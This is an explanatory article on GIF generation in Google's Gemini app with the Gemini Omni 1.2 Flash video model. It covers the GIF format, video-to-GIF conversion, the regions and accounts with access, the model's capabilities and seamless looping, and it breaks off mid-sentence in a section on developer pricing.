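# GIF generation in Google's Gemini app with the Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash model

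## How a GIF file works and how a video becomes one

Google's AI assistant, the Gemini app, can turn a written request, a picture or a video clip into a short, silent animation that repeats. Google announced the feature on 20 November 2026. It uses Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, an AI model that produces and edits video. According to *Gemini can now be your go-to source for making GIFs* (McNeal, 2026), each animation lasts about three seconds, and users can copy it into a message or save it as a .gif file.

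The GIF format dates from 1987. It allows at most 256 colours per image and has no sound, and frame delays are set in hundredths of a second. Omni produces ordinary video, so software has to convert it to GIF, and much of the GIF's appearance and file size depends on that conversion.

### The GIF format

CompuServe, an American online service, released the Graphics Interchange Format in June 1987 so that owners of many different computers could download colour pictures. A single file could already hold several images. Two years later, a second version, GIF89a, added transparent pixels and a delay after each image, which allowed a series of images to play as an animation. CompuServe's specification, *Graphics Interchange Format* (1990), includes a note near the end that describes GIF as "not intended as a platform for animation", although limited animation is possible.

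A tiny example is enough to see the parts of such a file. *What's in a GIF?* (2023) contains a byte-by-byte account of an animation with a single pixel, which switches between white and black. The whole file takes 91 bytes:

| Part of the file | Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 6 | The characters "GIF89a" |
| Screen descriptor | 7 | Width and height, and the size of the palette |
| Palette | 12 | Four colours, three bytes each |
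| Looping block | 19 | The name "NETSCAPE2.0" and a repeat count |
| First frame | 23 | Delay, position, size and compressed pixels |
| Second frame | 23 | The same for the other colour |
| Trailer | 1 | A mark for the end of the file |

A frame is one still picture in the animation, and a longer GIF has more of them. The GIF specification has no block type for sound.

The palette, a table of at most 256 colours, affects how a GIF looks more than any other part of the file. In ordinary digital video, each pixel can be any of about 16.7 million colours, made by mixing red, green and blue at 256 levels each. A GIF pixel has only one number, which gives a position in the palette. The palette can hold any of the 16.7 million colours, so a GIF of a forest can have 200 greens and almost no red. Its length must be a power of two, a rule that *What's In A GIF*, part of the manual for the free software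 library GIFLIB, traces to the price of memory in the 1980s. A picture with 130 colours therefore needs a table for 256, which takes 768 bytes. All the frames can share one palette, or a frame can have its own.

Timing is just as coarse, because the file stores each frame's delay as a whole number of hundredths of a second. The blinking pixel had a delay of 1,024 milliseconds in the image editor, and the exported file holds the value 102, so each frame is about four milliseconds shorter. Nobody would notice that in a blinking pixel, but the rounding matters more in video, where a frame lasts only about four hundredths of a second.

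Under the 1989 specification, GIF89a, an animation plays once and stops. Netscape added looping in 1995, in version 2.0 of its web browser. The specification lets software makers add their own data, and Netscape used this to add a block that holds a repeat count from 0 to 65,535, where zero means forever. *What's in a GIF?* recounts that a Netscape programmer told the owner of a hobby website about the looping mechanism while the browser was still in testing. The owner promoted it on the site, and by 1997 Netscape's own site linked to that page for an explanation. Most browsers now support the block, though it never became part of GIF89a.

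The block only sends the player back to the first frame. If a dog is halfway through a jump in the last frame and sitting in the first, it appears to snap back. The loop is seamless only if the pictures themselves lead from the last frame into the first without a visible jump.

Before the pixels go into the file, an encoder (the program that writes the GIF) compresses them with a method called LZW, after Abraham Lempel, Jacob Ziv and Terry Welch. It is lossless, so the viewer's software recovers exactly the pixel numbers that went in. The encoder begins with a table that has one code for each palette colour, and it adds a code whenever a new run of pixels turns up. Suppose a row starts with ten pixels of the same blue, number 40 in a palette of 256:

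1. The encoder writes code 40 for the first pixel and adds code 258, meaning two blues. (Codes 256 and 257 have fixed jobs: one clears the table and the other marks the end of the image.)
2. It writes 258 for the next two pixels and adds 259, meaning three blues.
3. It writes 259 for the next three and adds 260, meaning four.
4. It writes 260 for the last four.

The ten pixels have shrunk from 80 bits to four codes totaling 36 bits. The decoder can rebuild the same table as it reads, so the file does not need to include it. Large areas of a single color compress much further. *What's in a GIF?* calculates that a square image of 4.3 billion black pixels would take up less than 3 MB.

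LZW compresses busy pictures much less effectively. In a 256-colour image, each code is 9 to 12 bits long and an uncompressed pixel takes 8 bits, so a code saves space only if it covers at least two pixels. If neighbouring pixels keep changing without repeating a pattern, the compressed data can be larger than the original. GIF therefore compresses logos and cartoons well but film footage poorly.

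LZW was also the subject of GIF's one major legal dispute. Unisys held a patent on it, and when the company reached a licensing agreement with CompuServe in 1994, angry developers designed PNG to replace GIF for still images. The patents had expired by 2004, and GIF was still the web's usual format for small animations.

People now use "GIF" to mean any short, silent clip that repeats, and messaging apps and websites often deliver these clips as video, in a format such as MP4. A video can look identical to a GIF file, but it is usually far smaller for the same footage because a video encoder can record how part of a picture moves from one frame to the next, which GIF cannot do. According to McNeal, Gemini's download option produces a file in .gif format, so the format's limits apply to it.

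### What a video generation model does

A video generation model is an AI model that makes video from a text description, images or existing video. Many such models use a technique called diffusion. During training, engineers add random noise to real clips, and the network learns to estimate the clean clip underneath. To make a new clip, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. The prompt, in numerical form, guides each step towards a clip that fits the description. The network refines all the frames together, which helps to keep a face or a jacket the same throughout the clip, a property called frame-to-frame consistency. Omni may or may not work in exactly this way. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*, the developer page for the previous version, 1.1, describes the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal method. The page gives an output rate of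 24 frames per second, and converting a video to a GIF has to start from a frame rate like this.

### From video to GIF, step by step

In the announcement McNeal quotes, Google promises smooth motion and consistent quality across frames but does not explain how the app turns Omni's video into a .gif file. Google's process may differ from the general method, which is well documented because free tools have converted videos to GIFs for years. The best known is FFmpeg, a general video-processing program. Another is gifski, an encoder designed to maximize picture quality.

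**Choosing the frames.** The software splits the video into still pictures, usually shrinks them, and may drop some. Keeping every second frame of a 24-frame-per-second video leaves 12 per second, which halves the amount of data but makes fast movement look jerky.

**Reducing the colours.** The next step is to choose a palette. In *Color quantization for GIF*, the FFmpeg developer Bœsch (2015) presented a method that goes through the video twice. The first pass picks a palette based on the colours in the clip, and the second replaces every pixel with a colour from that palette. BIT-101 (2021), a programming blog, explains the commands for both passes. The first command produces a 16 by 16 pixel image whose 256 pixels are the palette.

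One palette for the whole clip keeps colours steady, but it has to cover everything that appears. If a clip cuts from a beach to a nightclub, the two scenes share 256 colours. FFmpeg can fit the palette to the whole picture, only the moving parts, or each frame separately, as *I'm converting a video to GIF file with ffmpeg*, a question-and-answer page, explains. A palette for each frame matches that frame's colours more closely, but a wall that never changes in the video may come out a slightly different grey from one frame to the next and seem to flicker.

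Even a well-chosen palette has gaps between its colours, which appear in a clear evening sky as bands with hard edges. **Dithering** hides the bands by mixing dots of the available colours so that the eye sees a colour in between. For example, if a patch of sky should have a brightness of 100 and the nearest palette entries are 80 and 120, an equal mix of the two averages 100 and looks about right from a normal distance.

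There are two main ways to place the dots. In error diffusion, the program picks the closest palette colour for a pixel and passes the error on to neighbouring pixels it hasn't processed yet. If one pixel comes out too dark, its neighbours tend to come out lighter. Bayer dithering uses a fixed grid, so a given colour at a given spot always gets the same dot. Error diffusion often looks more natural in a still image, but in an animation a small change in one place can rearrange the dots across areas where nothing has moved. gifski also dithers over time, varying the dots between frames so that the eye blends them. Whatever the method, the dots and the smaller palette alter the picture's fine detail, which is also where an invisible watermark would sit.

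**Storing only what changes.** A GIF frame can be a rectangle smaller than the full picture, with its own position, and the viewer's software can leave the previous frame in place around it. Within the rectangle, the encoder can set one palette entry as transparent, and the old pixel stays on screen wherever that entry appears. If only a cat's tail moves in a clip, the later frames need to store little more than the tail.

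The same trick partly gets around the colour limit. Each stored image can have only 256 colours, but if some pixels on screen are left over from an earlier frame with a different palette, the viewer sees more than 256 at once. This is probably the basis for gifski's claim of thousands of colours per frame.

Dithering and transparency interfere with each other. If the dots on the sofa shift with every frame, the encoder treats the sofa as changed and has to store it again. Bœsch ran into this problem. The new palettes gave a clearly better picture, but the dithering was so noisy that the files were of "indecent" size, and switching the transparency feature off often made them smaller. In test results from later the same day, in *Color quantization for GIF*, one clip came to 36 and 38 MB in the two versions with error diffusion, against 12 to 14 MB in the other three. That is a single clip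 and an early version of the software, so the exact ratio means little. The trade-off remains, and FFmpeg still uses a form of error diffusion by default.

**Compressing and writing the file.** Finally, the encoder compresses each frame with LZW, writes the frame delays and adds the block that makes the GIF loop. LZW is lossless, so any loss of quality comes from earlier steps.

### The arithmetic for a three-second clip

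A three-second video at 24 frames per second has 72 frames. Each should stay on screen for about 4.17 hundredths of a second, but a GIF can only store delays in whole hundredths. The clip would last 2.88 seconds with a delay of 4 for every frame, or 3.6 seconds with a delay of 5. An encoder can mix the two to get the right length. Five delays of 4 and one of 5 add up to 25 hundredths for six frames, and repeating that pattern twelve times gives 72 frames in exactly three seconds. Every sixth frame stays on screen a hundredth of a second longer than the others, which few people would notice.

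Now suppose that each frame is 480 by 270 pixels, a modest widescreen size. That is 129,600 pixels, and with a palette of 256 each pixel takes one byte. So before compression:

480 × 270 × 72 = 9,331,200 bytes, or about 9.3 MB

The same frames in full colour, at three bytes per pixel, would take 28 MB, so the palette alone reduces the size by two thirds. The rest of the file, made up of one shared palette, the looping block and the control data for 72 frames, takes roughly 2 kB. Giving every frame its own palette would add only about 55 kB.

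The general formula is width × height × frames per second × seconds. Changing one thing at a time gives the following sizes, all before compression:

| Picture size | Frames per second | Length | Frames | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 × 270 | 24 | 3 s | 72 | 9.3 MB |
| 480 × 270 | 12 | 3 s | 36 | 4.7 MB |
| 240 × 135 | 24 | 3 s | 72 | 2.3 MB |
| 480 × 270 | 24 | 10 s | 240 | 31.1 MB |
| 1280 × 720 | 24 | 3 s | 72 | 66.4 MB |

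A GIF's file size changes in proportion to its length and frame rate. Picture size has a stronger effect, since halving both the width and the height leaves a quarter of the pixels, so people who need a smaller file usually start by shrinking the picture.

The savings from the last two steps depend on the clip. If the background stays still and all the movement fits in a rectangle of 240 by 135 pixels, the encoder stores one full frame and 71 small ones. This reduces the 9.3 MB to 2.4 MB before LZW compression. If the camera moves, nearly every pixel changes, so the encoder can skip almost none of them.

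FFmpeg Cookbook's *gif creation* gives approximate sizes for finished GIFs. A five-second GIF that is 480 pixels wide and runs at 15 frames per second takes 3 to 8 MB, though the page warns that clips with a lot of movement produce much larger files. In widescreen, that clip would have 75 frames and take 9.7 MB before compression. The three-second clip above has a very similar uncompressed size, so 3 to 8 MB is a fair expectation for it too. In the page's other examples, which are 240 to 640 pixels wide, the finished GIF is roughly 30% to 90% of the uncompressed size. An MP4 of the same footage would normally be a small fraction of the GIF's size.

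Short clips suit the format because each extra second adds about as much to the file size as the one before. Ten seconds at the same settings would take up perhaps 10 to 25 MB, which is large for a group chat. A short clip is also more likely to stay in one place with one set of colours, which a palette of 256 can match more closely. A 19-byte block makes the animation loop, so three seconds can repeat indefinitely with almost no increase in file size.

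## GIF generation in the Gemini app and who can use it

Google announced GIF generation in the Gemini app on 20 November in two posts on X. In the first, it promised everything "from looping photo effects to funny memes". *Plus besoin de chercher le GIF parfait, Gemini peut maintenant le créer* (Ny Ando A., 2026) quotes the second, which covers how to start and who has access. All subscribers to a paid Google AI plan (AI Plus, Pro or Ultra) can make GIFs. The feature is also free in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Germany and France. Several news reports described narrower access, partly because Google's help page did not match the post.

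### The October app code

The first public sign of the feature came more than six weeks earlier. On 5 October, the Japanese site Jetstream, which takes apart new versions of Android apps to look for unfinished features, examined version 17.64.13 of the Google app. 石井 (2026), in *「Gemini」生成画像のGIFアニメーション化対応へ【アプリ解析】*, reported code for a small "Animate image" button that would sit on top of a picture Gemini had made, beside the download button. The code also contained the prompt "animate this image into a GIF", so tapping the button would probably send that prompt to Gemini as if the user had typed it. The code kept the button hidden by default, and 石井 had not yet seen it working. Google's launch instructions do not mention the button.

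The October code shows that Google was already working on GIFs a month before OpenAI introduced them in ChatGPT on 4 November. Google still released its feature second, and McNeal describes it as "playing a bit of catch-up" with OpenAI. The code also predates the public release of Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November, and it does not indicate which model Google then planned to use.

### Making a GIF

Suppose someone in Toronto with a free account wants a GIF of their cat firing lasers from its eyes. (Google's own example is close to this. According to Козачинский (2026), in *Gemini теперь создает GIF-анимации по текстовому запросу*, it shows a woman who has added laser eyes to a photo of herself.)

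Users can ask for a GIF in Gemini's main chat, or they can open the image or video tool, choose GIF in the format picker and describe the animation there. In the main chat, it is probably wise to include the word "GIF", since Gemini can also produce still images and ordinary video.

A written description is enough to make a GIF, but the model will then invent a cat. An owner who wants their own cat in the GIF can upload photos as references, which show the model how a person, object or style should look. Ny Ando A. says the maximum is five images and one video. Google's help page *Generate videos with Gemini Apps* listed the same limits for ordinary Omni videos in August 2026, which suggests that GIFs use much of the same technology as the video tool.

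If so, the GIF's shape may also follow the video tool's rules. A video made from text alone is landscape unless the user chooses otherwise, while a video based on an upload takes the upload's shape. An upright phone photo of the cat would then produce an upright GIF.

People who don't know what to ask for can pick a template and adapt the request. Ammon News' *Forget searching for GIFs, Gemini can now make its own*, a repost of a Digital Trends article, mentions templates for reaction memes.

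The user then has to wait for the GIF. Google warned in August that a video may take a few minutes to generate, during which the user cannot continue in the same chat but can open a new one. It has not given a separate figure for GIFs. A three-second GIF may well take less time than a longer video, but even a minute is slow for a reaction in a busy group chat, where the conversation may have moved on.

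If the lasers in the clip come out of the cat's ears, the owner can ask for a correction in the same conversation. Banasiak (2026), in *Gemini pozazdrościło ChatGPT. Dostajemy nową, przydatną funkcję*, lists changes to objects, characters and the look of the scene as possible edits. For ordinary videos, the August help page also lists camera angles and says users can add new references with each request, so a second photo of the cat might help if a written correction doesn't work. A prompt may also be the easiest way to fix a visible jump at the end of the loop, for example by asking for a movement that returns to its starting point, such as a nod.

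Finally, the owner downloads the GIF or pastes it into a message, an email or a document. The video tool can also generate sound on request, but GIFs can't carry sound.

The launch coverage makes it hard to judge how well GIF generation works in practice. McNeal, Banasiak, Ny Ando A. and Digital Trends all describe the feature without reporting any tests, so they give no figures for how often a request succeeds, how long it takes or how many loops have a visible jump. Digital Trends, in the text reposted by Ammon News, leaves open whether the results are "actually meme-worthy". Google chose the laser-eyes example for its own publicity, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary user will get.

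### Starting from a video

Users can apparently make GIFs from text or photos wherever the feature is available. Banasiak, who used Google's help page as a source, writes that they can start from a video only in supported regions, but doesn't name the regions.

According to the August help page for Omni videos, users could not upload a video for editing in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the United Kingdom or some US states. The UK, Germany and France, three of the eight countries with free GIFs, were among the restricted places.

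The same list may not apply to GIFs. Ny Ando A.'s article, written for French readers, includes video among the possible inputs without warning that it might not work in France. Google may have relaxed the rule since August, or the article may describe the feature in general. Until Google publishes a list for GIFs, users in France can expect to make them from photos, but perhaps not from videos.

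### Which countries and which accounts

On the day of the announcement, McNeal listed seven countries as the only ones with access, omitting France. Козачинский repeated the list two days later. On 21 November, Banasiak listed all eight countries, including France, but wrote that users there needed a subscription. Tamindir's *Android'deki Yapay Zeka Asistanınız Sizin İçin GIF Oluşturabilecek* reported the same day that the feature was not available in Turkey, and *Dopo ChatGPT, anche Gemini ora permette di creare GIF* reported something similar for Italy.

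Google named France in its post of 20 November. McNeal links to Google's help page, which may have had a shorter list at the time.

Google's wording leaves it unclear whether subscribers outside the eight countries can make GIFs. The company says GIFs are "available to all Google AI subscribers and free of charge in" those countries. The sentence makes more sense if subscribers have access everywhere and the list of countries applies only to free accounts, which is how Ny Ando A. and Digital Trends both read it. If the list applied to subscribers too, there would be no reason to mention them, because everyone in those countries can use the feature for free.

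The help page probably explains Banasiak's version. According to Ammon News, the page still listed a Google AI plan as a requirement on 22 November, two days after Google announced free access. It is more likely that the page was out of date than that the announcement was wrong, particularly since the announcement names each country with free access.

As of 23 November 2026, the evidence best supports the view that GIFs are free in eight countries and open to paying subscribers elsewhere. If so, the feature reaches far more countries, because Google offers its AI Pro plan in more than 150. Tamindir and the Italian report would then be right about free accounts but probably wrong about paid ones. Because the rollout is gradual, a subscriber in Istanbul or Rome, or someone in Toronto, might not have found the GIF option that weekend.

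The table combines this reading with the August rules on video uploads, which may have changed since.

| Where the user is | Free account | Paid Google AI plan | Uploading a video to edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Not in some states |
| United Kingdom, Germany, France | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rest of the European Economic Area, Switzerland | No | Yes | No |
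| Other countries where Google sells the plans | No | Yes | Yes |

GIF generation gives free users a new way to use Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. When Google released the model on 5 November, using it in the Gemini app required AI Ultra, according to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026). People without a subscription could try some of its abilities, but only in two other Google products, Flow and Google Vids. On 20 November, Google opened the model to free Gemini accounts in eight countries, but only for silent three-second clips rather than the 15-second videos it can make.

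### Usage limits

Google does not appear to have published a daily GIF limit for any type of account. The Gemini app has general usage limits that depend on the plan. Google advertises AI Pro, which costs $19.99 a month, as having four times the limits of a free account.

Video can use up a quota quickly. In mid-2026, a bug caused one or two Omni videos to consume a user's entire quota, according to The Decoder's *Google fixes several bugs in Gemini usage limits*. Google fixed it, doubled the number of Omni videos for Ultra subscribers and stopped counting failed requests towards the quota. GIFs come from the same family of models, so they probably count towards the same quota. A correction probably counts too, since the model has to produce a new clip, and a GIF that merely gets a detail wrong is unlikely to qualify as a failed request. It would therefore help if the cat's owner specified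 in the first request which cat to show, what it does and where the lasers come from.

### Age limits and work or school accounts

Google's age rules come from pages about its paid plans and still images, and the available versions of those pages predate the launch. To use Gemini with a Google AI plan, a person must be at least 13 in most countries, or older where local rules require it. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the minimum age is 18.

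Image generation has a stricter age rule. As of April 2026, Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* required users signed in to a personal account to be at least 18 (or the applicable age in their country). A 15-year-old in Canada could therefore have a paid plan but be unable to generate images. That teenager probably can't make GIFs either, because Google offers them through the image tool as well as the video tool, but Google's announcement doesn't mention age.

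Access is less clear for work and school accounts. The Google AI plans are for personal accounts, so "all Google AI subscribers" does not necessarily include an employee whose company pays for Gemini. For still images, Google applies different terms to work and school accounts depending on the licence, and school accounts may have additional access restrictions. An employee or student who cannot find GIF in the format picker may have an account that excludes it, or the rollout may not have reached them yet.

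## What Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash can do

Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash is the third version of a video model that Google first released in May 2026. It can animate a photo, copy a person or object from reference pictures, edit a clip over several requests, and fill in the motion between two frames. If the two frames are the same picture, the clip can loop, though the movement may still jerk at the join. Much of the detailed documentation describes version 1.1, released in August, but 1.2 probably works in nearly the same way.

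### Three versions in six months

Google launched Omni Flash on 19 May at its annual developer conference. The model made ten-second clips with matching sound, according to WaveSpeedAI's *Gemini Omni Flash Shipped* (2026). In *Introducing Gemini Omni*, Google offered it to paying subscribers in the Gemini app and Flow, and for free on YouTube Shorts and in the YouTube Create app. Developers got a preview on 30 June, according to a timeline by Agentpedia, a third-party guide.

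Version 1.1 followed on 27 August. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* announced support for first and last frames, cheap drafts at 360p, upscaling to 4K and short video clips as references. Version 1.1 could also use up to the last ten seconds of an existing video to continue it, while earlier models used only the final second.

Nangia (2026) announced the current version in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* on 5 November, with 15-second clips, stronger consistency and 30% lower prices. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), an entry in a software directory, gives more detailed figures from Google's developer pages. Developers can extend a 1.2 video in stages to 30 seconds, down from 40 seconds for a 1.1 video.

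The table gives the developer specifications. The price for 1.1 comes from *Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 Pricing*, a blog post by the vendor Atlas Cloud, and the price for the first version comes from Google's price list in August.

| | Omni Flash | Omni 1.1 Flash | Omni 1.2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 19 May 2026 | 27 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Length of one clip | Up to 10 s | 3 to 10 s | 3 to 15 s |
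| Resolution | 720p | 360p, 720p, 1080p, 4K | 360p, 720p, 1080p, 4K |
| Frames per second | Not listed separately | 24 | 24 |
| Inputs | Text, images, video | Text, up to 10 images, up to 3 videos | Text, images, video of up to 15 s |
| Price per second at 720p | About $0.10 | $0.10 | About $0.07 |

Google's documents are inconsistent about whether Gemini Omni Flash accepts audio as input. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), a short technical summary of the first version, includes audio files among the inputs. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* and *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* list audio input as unsupported for developers. The difference matters little for GIFs, which have no sound.

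Oberoi reports that developers can set the length of a 1.2 clip to any whole number of seconds from 3 to 15. Gemini's GIFs last about three seconds, the shortest length developers can choose. Google has not explained why it chose this length for GIFs, but shorter clips cost less to generate and make smaller files.

The higher resolutions add little for a GIF. The model produces 720p by default, and the 1080p and 4K versions are upscaled. Even a widescreen 360p frame, at 640 by 360 pixels, is bigger than many GIFs. Google hasn't disclosed which resolution the app uses. In version 1.1, developers could choose only landscape or portrait, so a square GIF would need cropping.

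### Animating a picture and following references

Users can upload a picture as the opening frame of a clip or as a reference. If a photo of a cat on a sofa is the opening frame, the GIF starts with the same sofa, lighting and pose, and the model generates what happens next. If the photo is a reference, the model uses only the cat's appearance, so the GIF can show the cat in a different setting, such as on the moon.

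Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, the developer guide to 1.1, pairs a drawing of a fish jumping out of water with a prompt for realistic footage that uses the drawing only as a guide to the movement and never shows it. If a prompt doesn't explain what a picture is for, the model infers its purpose. Developers can avoid this with a setting that names the task, such as turning an image into a video or editing an existing video. In the Gemini app, it probably helps to state the picture's purpose in the prompt, for example "start with this photo" or "use this photo only to show what my cat looks like".

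The model can also combine references. One of Google's examples uses a picture of a cat and another of yarn to make a video of the cat batting at the yarn. TrustList gives a limit of six reference images for 1.2, but the Gemini app reportedly accepts only five. Photos from several angles should help, because the model has to invent any part of the cat that the photos don't show.

A video reference can supply movement as well as appearance. In an example from the 1.1 announcement, Google uploads clips of three dancers and has a dog, an octopus and a bear perform their dances together. Each clip can last up to three seconds, which is long enough to supply the movement for an entire GIF. The developer guide allows three reference clips but warns that prompts with several videos may give worse results. The Gemini app reportedly takes only one video, so this matters less there.

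Omni's defaults suit longer videos better than GIFs. Google warns that the model tends to produce a story in several shots unless the prompt asks for a single shot. In a three-second GIF, three shots would last about one second each and might have to share a single palette of 256 colours. Google may already add an instruction about this when someone chooses GIF in the app. If not, adding "a single continuous shot, no scene cuts" to the prompt is useful. The guide's sample prompt for a continuous shot would make a good GIF. It describes a tabby on a windowsill, with a slowly twitching tail and ears that turn towards small noises.

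Captions are riskier, because Google DeepMind said in May that the first version still struggled with perfectly accurate text. According to the guide, text will be correct and readable, and it helps to spell out the exact words, including any on background signs. A user who needs a particular caption on a meme can add it afterwards in an image editor to be sure the spelling is right.

### Keeping the cat the same cat

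In a three-second clip of a cat, the cat has to look the same in all 72 frames. Video models can fail at this gradually, as when a red collar drifts towards orange, or abruptly, as when a paw merges with a cushion. Errors are especially likely when something goes out of view and comes back. For example, a cat that turns its head away may turn back with its white patch on the other cheek.

In the announcement that Oberoi quotes, Google says 1.2 is more consistent "from the first to the last frame", with less drift and morphing. The quoted passage contains no measurements, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement is.

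Short clips leave less time for drift, but looping makes drift easier to see because the first frame plays right after the last. Suppose the collar gets brighter by one level out of 256 in each frame. Nobody would notice a single step, but after 71 steps the collar is 71 levels brighter. It then snaps back to its original colour when the GIF restarts, every three seconds.

Small inconsistencies also make the file bigger, because the GIF encoder has to store a slightly shimmering wall again in every frame.

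### Correcting a clip over several turns

Omni can edit a clip it has already made. In Google's example, the first request produces a video of a woman playing the violin outdoors, and the second is "Make the violin invisible." The model uses the first video as context, so the developer does not need to upload it or describe the woman again. Each request produces a complete new video.

The guide recommends short instructions because long descriptions can cause unwanted changes. One example starts with a detailed request about a small black cat that runs in from the right, jumps onto a man's lap and gets stroked. The shorter version is just a cat jumping onto his lap and the man petting it, followed by "Keep everything else the same." If the lasers come out of the cat's ears, a similar instruction would be "Move the lasers to the eyes. Keep everything else the same."

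The guide to 1.1 already described turn-by-turn editing without starting over, which Oberoi presents as an advance in 1.2. The new version therefore probably improves on it by preserving the rest of the picture more reliably. In May, Google DeepMind named complete consistency throughout edits as a known weakness. After four or five corrections to a GIF, it may work better to put them all into one new prompt.

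An edit can also spoil a good loop. If the owner asks for a hat and the model draws it slightly higher in the last frame than in the first, the hat will jump each time the GIF repeats.

### Why the same picture at both ends can close a loop

Since version 1.1, developers have been able to give Omni two pictures and have it generate a video that goes from one to the other. Google's example starts with a green forest at sunrise and ends with a snowy one under the stars. In 1.2, these clips can last from three to ten seconds, according to TrustList.

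A developer can also label one image as both the first frame and the last, and the model generates movement that starts and ends on that image. The guide recommends this for making "a video that loops". With a photo of a sitting cat, the model might show the cat yawning, stretching and settling back into its original pose.

This guarantees that everything is in the right place at the join, provided the model reproduces the picture accurately. It doesn't guarantee that everything is moving in the right way. If x(t) is the position of an object at time t in a clip lasting T seconds, using one picture at both ends gives:

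x(0) = x(T)

A smooth loop also needs the object's velocity, its speed and direction, to match:

x′(0) = x′(T)

A still picture says almost nothing about velocity. Take a photo of a playground swing at its lowest point. The clip could begin with the swing moving right and end with it passing the same point on its way back, moving left. The first and last frames are identical, yet when the GIF repeats, the swing arrives moving left and instantly sets off to the right, as if it had hit a wall. If the clip covered one full swing, out to both sides and back, it would end with the swing moving right again and the loop would look natural. (A real swing with ropes a little over two metres long takes about three seconds to do this, so the timing would even be realistic.)

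A difference in speed causes a milder fault. If the model starts the motion gradually and slows it down at the end, nothing jumps, but the whole picture seems to pause every three seconds. This looks odd in a waterfall but normal in a nod or a blink, which start and end at rest.

If the first and last frames of a GIF are identical, the motion stops for one frame each time the GIF loops. Suppose a wheel makes one full turn in 72 frames, moving in 71 equal steps of about 5.07 degrees. Leaving out the last frame removes the pause, because the step from the end back to the start is then also about 5.07 degrees. The GIF then has 71 frames and lasts 2.96 seconds.

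Google mentions "seamless looping clips" as a use for first and last frames, but it has not explained how the Gemini app makes its GIFs loop. The app may use the same picture as the first and last frame, or it may prompt the model for a looping movement. For a text-only request, the first approach would require the app to generate the picture before animating it.

### A published method for seamless loops

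Academic researchers have found ways to handle position and movement together. *Mobius* (Bi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing diffusion model, which works by gradually removing noise, to generate looping videos from a text prompt. The model needs no further training. Google has not said that Omni uses a method like this.

A diffusion model normally keeps each part of a video clip consistent with the parts around it. But nothing comes before the beginning or after the end, so this process doesn't help the two fit together.

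Mobius turns the line into a ring. The model works with latents, compressed pieces of data that each stand for a short stretch of video. Before each new denoising step, the method takes the latent at the front and moves it to the back. With six latents, A to F, it goes like this:

1. The model removes a little noise from A B C D E F. At this point F and A are at opposite ends.
2. A moves to the back, and the model works on B C D E F A. F and A are now neighbours, so the model makes them fit together. The break is between A and B.
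3. B moves to the back, giving C D E F A B, with the break between B and C.
4. The shifting continues until the original order comes round again, and then the cycle repeats.

In a run of 48 steps, F and A would be neighbours in 40 of them, as often as any other pair. The break never stays in one place long enough to become a visible jump. The model has learned from real footage how movement continues, and it applies this to the join between F and A. A swing moving left at the end of F should still be moving left at the start of A.

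The ring can be longer than the video the model can process at once, which allows longer loops. The method starts from text rather than a photo, which is a drawback for someone who wants a GIF of their own cat. Some subjects are also hard to loop by any method, such as a candle that burns down and would have to become tall again before the loop repeats.

### What Google has disclosed about the model

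Google DeepMind's model card for the first version has one sentence on architecture, which describes Omni Flash as a transformer-based model that accepts text, images, video and audio. A transformer is a neural network in which every part of the input can affect how the network handles every other part, and most chatbots use one. Being transformer-based doesn't establish whether Omni is a diffusion model, since many diffusion models use a transformer to remove the noise.

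The card doesn't give the model's size or explain how it turns a prompt into consistent frames. Google's promotional material refers to "real-world reasoning" and an understanding of physics, but these phrases describe the results Google wants people to expect and aren't evidence of how the model works internally.

The training data consisted of video, audio, images and text. The video and audio had captions at several levels of detail, and software wrote some of the captions. Google DeepMind filtered the videos for quality, safety and legal compliance and removed clips whose content was too similar. It doesn't disclose the videos' sources, number or dates, or whether they include material that people uploaded to YouTube.

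The card lists complex motion as a weakness, along with inaccurate text and inconsistent edits. A GIF of a cat blinking is therefore a safer request than one of a cat breakdancing, particularly if the dance has to end in the position where it began. Agentpedia reports that Google DeepMind updated the card in August to cover 1.1, and later versions of the model may have reduced these problems.

According to the developer guide, as of late October Google fully supported prompts only in English and had not evaluated other languages. This could affect users in Germany, France, Japan and South Korea, four of the eight countries where Gemini's GIFs are free. The app may translate a request before passing it to Omni, but if a prompt in Korean gives a poor result, it's worth trying English.

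### Evidence of quality

There is little published evidence about Omni's quality. In May, Google DeepMind withheld its evaluation results and promised to release them when developers got access. It planned to test five abilities: generating video with sound from text, from an image and from references, editing video, and generating still images. The planned tests did not include looping, and the model card does not give the length of the test clips.

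In its August announcement of 1.1, Google says the model generates 360p drafts up to 60% faster than 720p video, but gives no figure for picture quality. It also quotes praise from several companies, including Figma, Runway and GMI Cloud, whose marketing chief says the details in Omni's videos "hold up under scrutiny". These companies offer the model to their own customers, so they have a reason to praise it, and none of the quotations includes test results.

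TrustList looked for an independent test of version 1.2 and found none. Such tests are usually blind-preference rankings, in which voters see two clips made from the same prompt by different models and choose the better one without knowing which model made which. A formula turns thousands of these votes into a score. The score is a reasonable way to compare general quality, but each vote combines realism, sharpness, movement and how well the clip follows the prompt, so a model could rank highly with clips that loop poorly. Voters would need to watch three-second clips on repeat for the score to be much use in judging GIFs.

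A simple automatic test could catch some bad loops by comparing the difference between the last and first frames with the usual difference between neighbouring frames. A much larger difference would indicate a jump, and one close to zero would indicate a repeated frame or a pause. The swing that bounces off an invisible wall would still pass, because its position changes by a normal amount at the join and only its direction is wrong. A good test would also have to track movement or use human viewers.

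### What a three-second clip costs developers

Google charges developers for video by the token, the unit of data that its models process. Google's August price list counts 5,792 tokens for each second of 720p video. Three seconds therefore come to:

5,792 × 3 = 17,376 tokens

At the list's price for the first version, $17.50 per million tokens, the clip costs about 30 cents. TrustList gives a price of $12 per million for version 1.2, with the same number of tokens per second:

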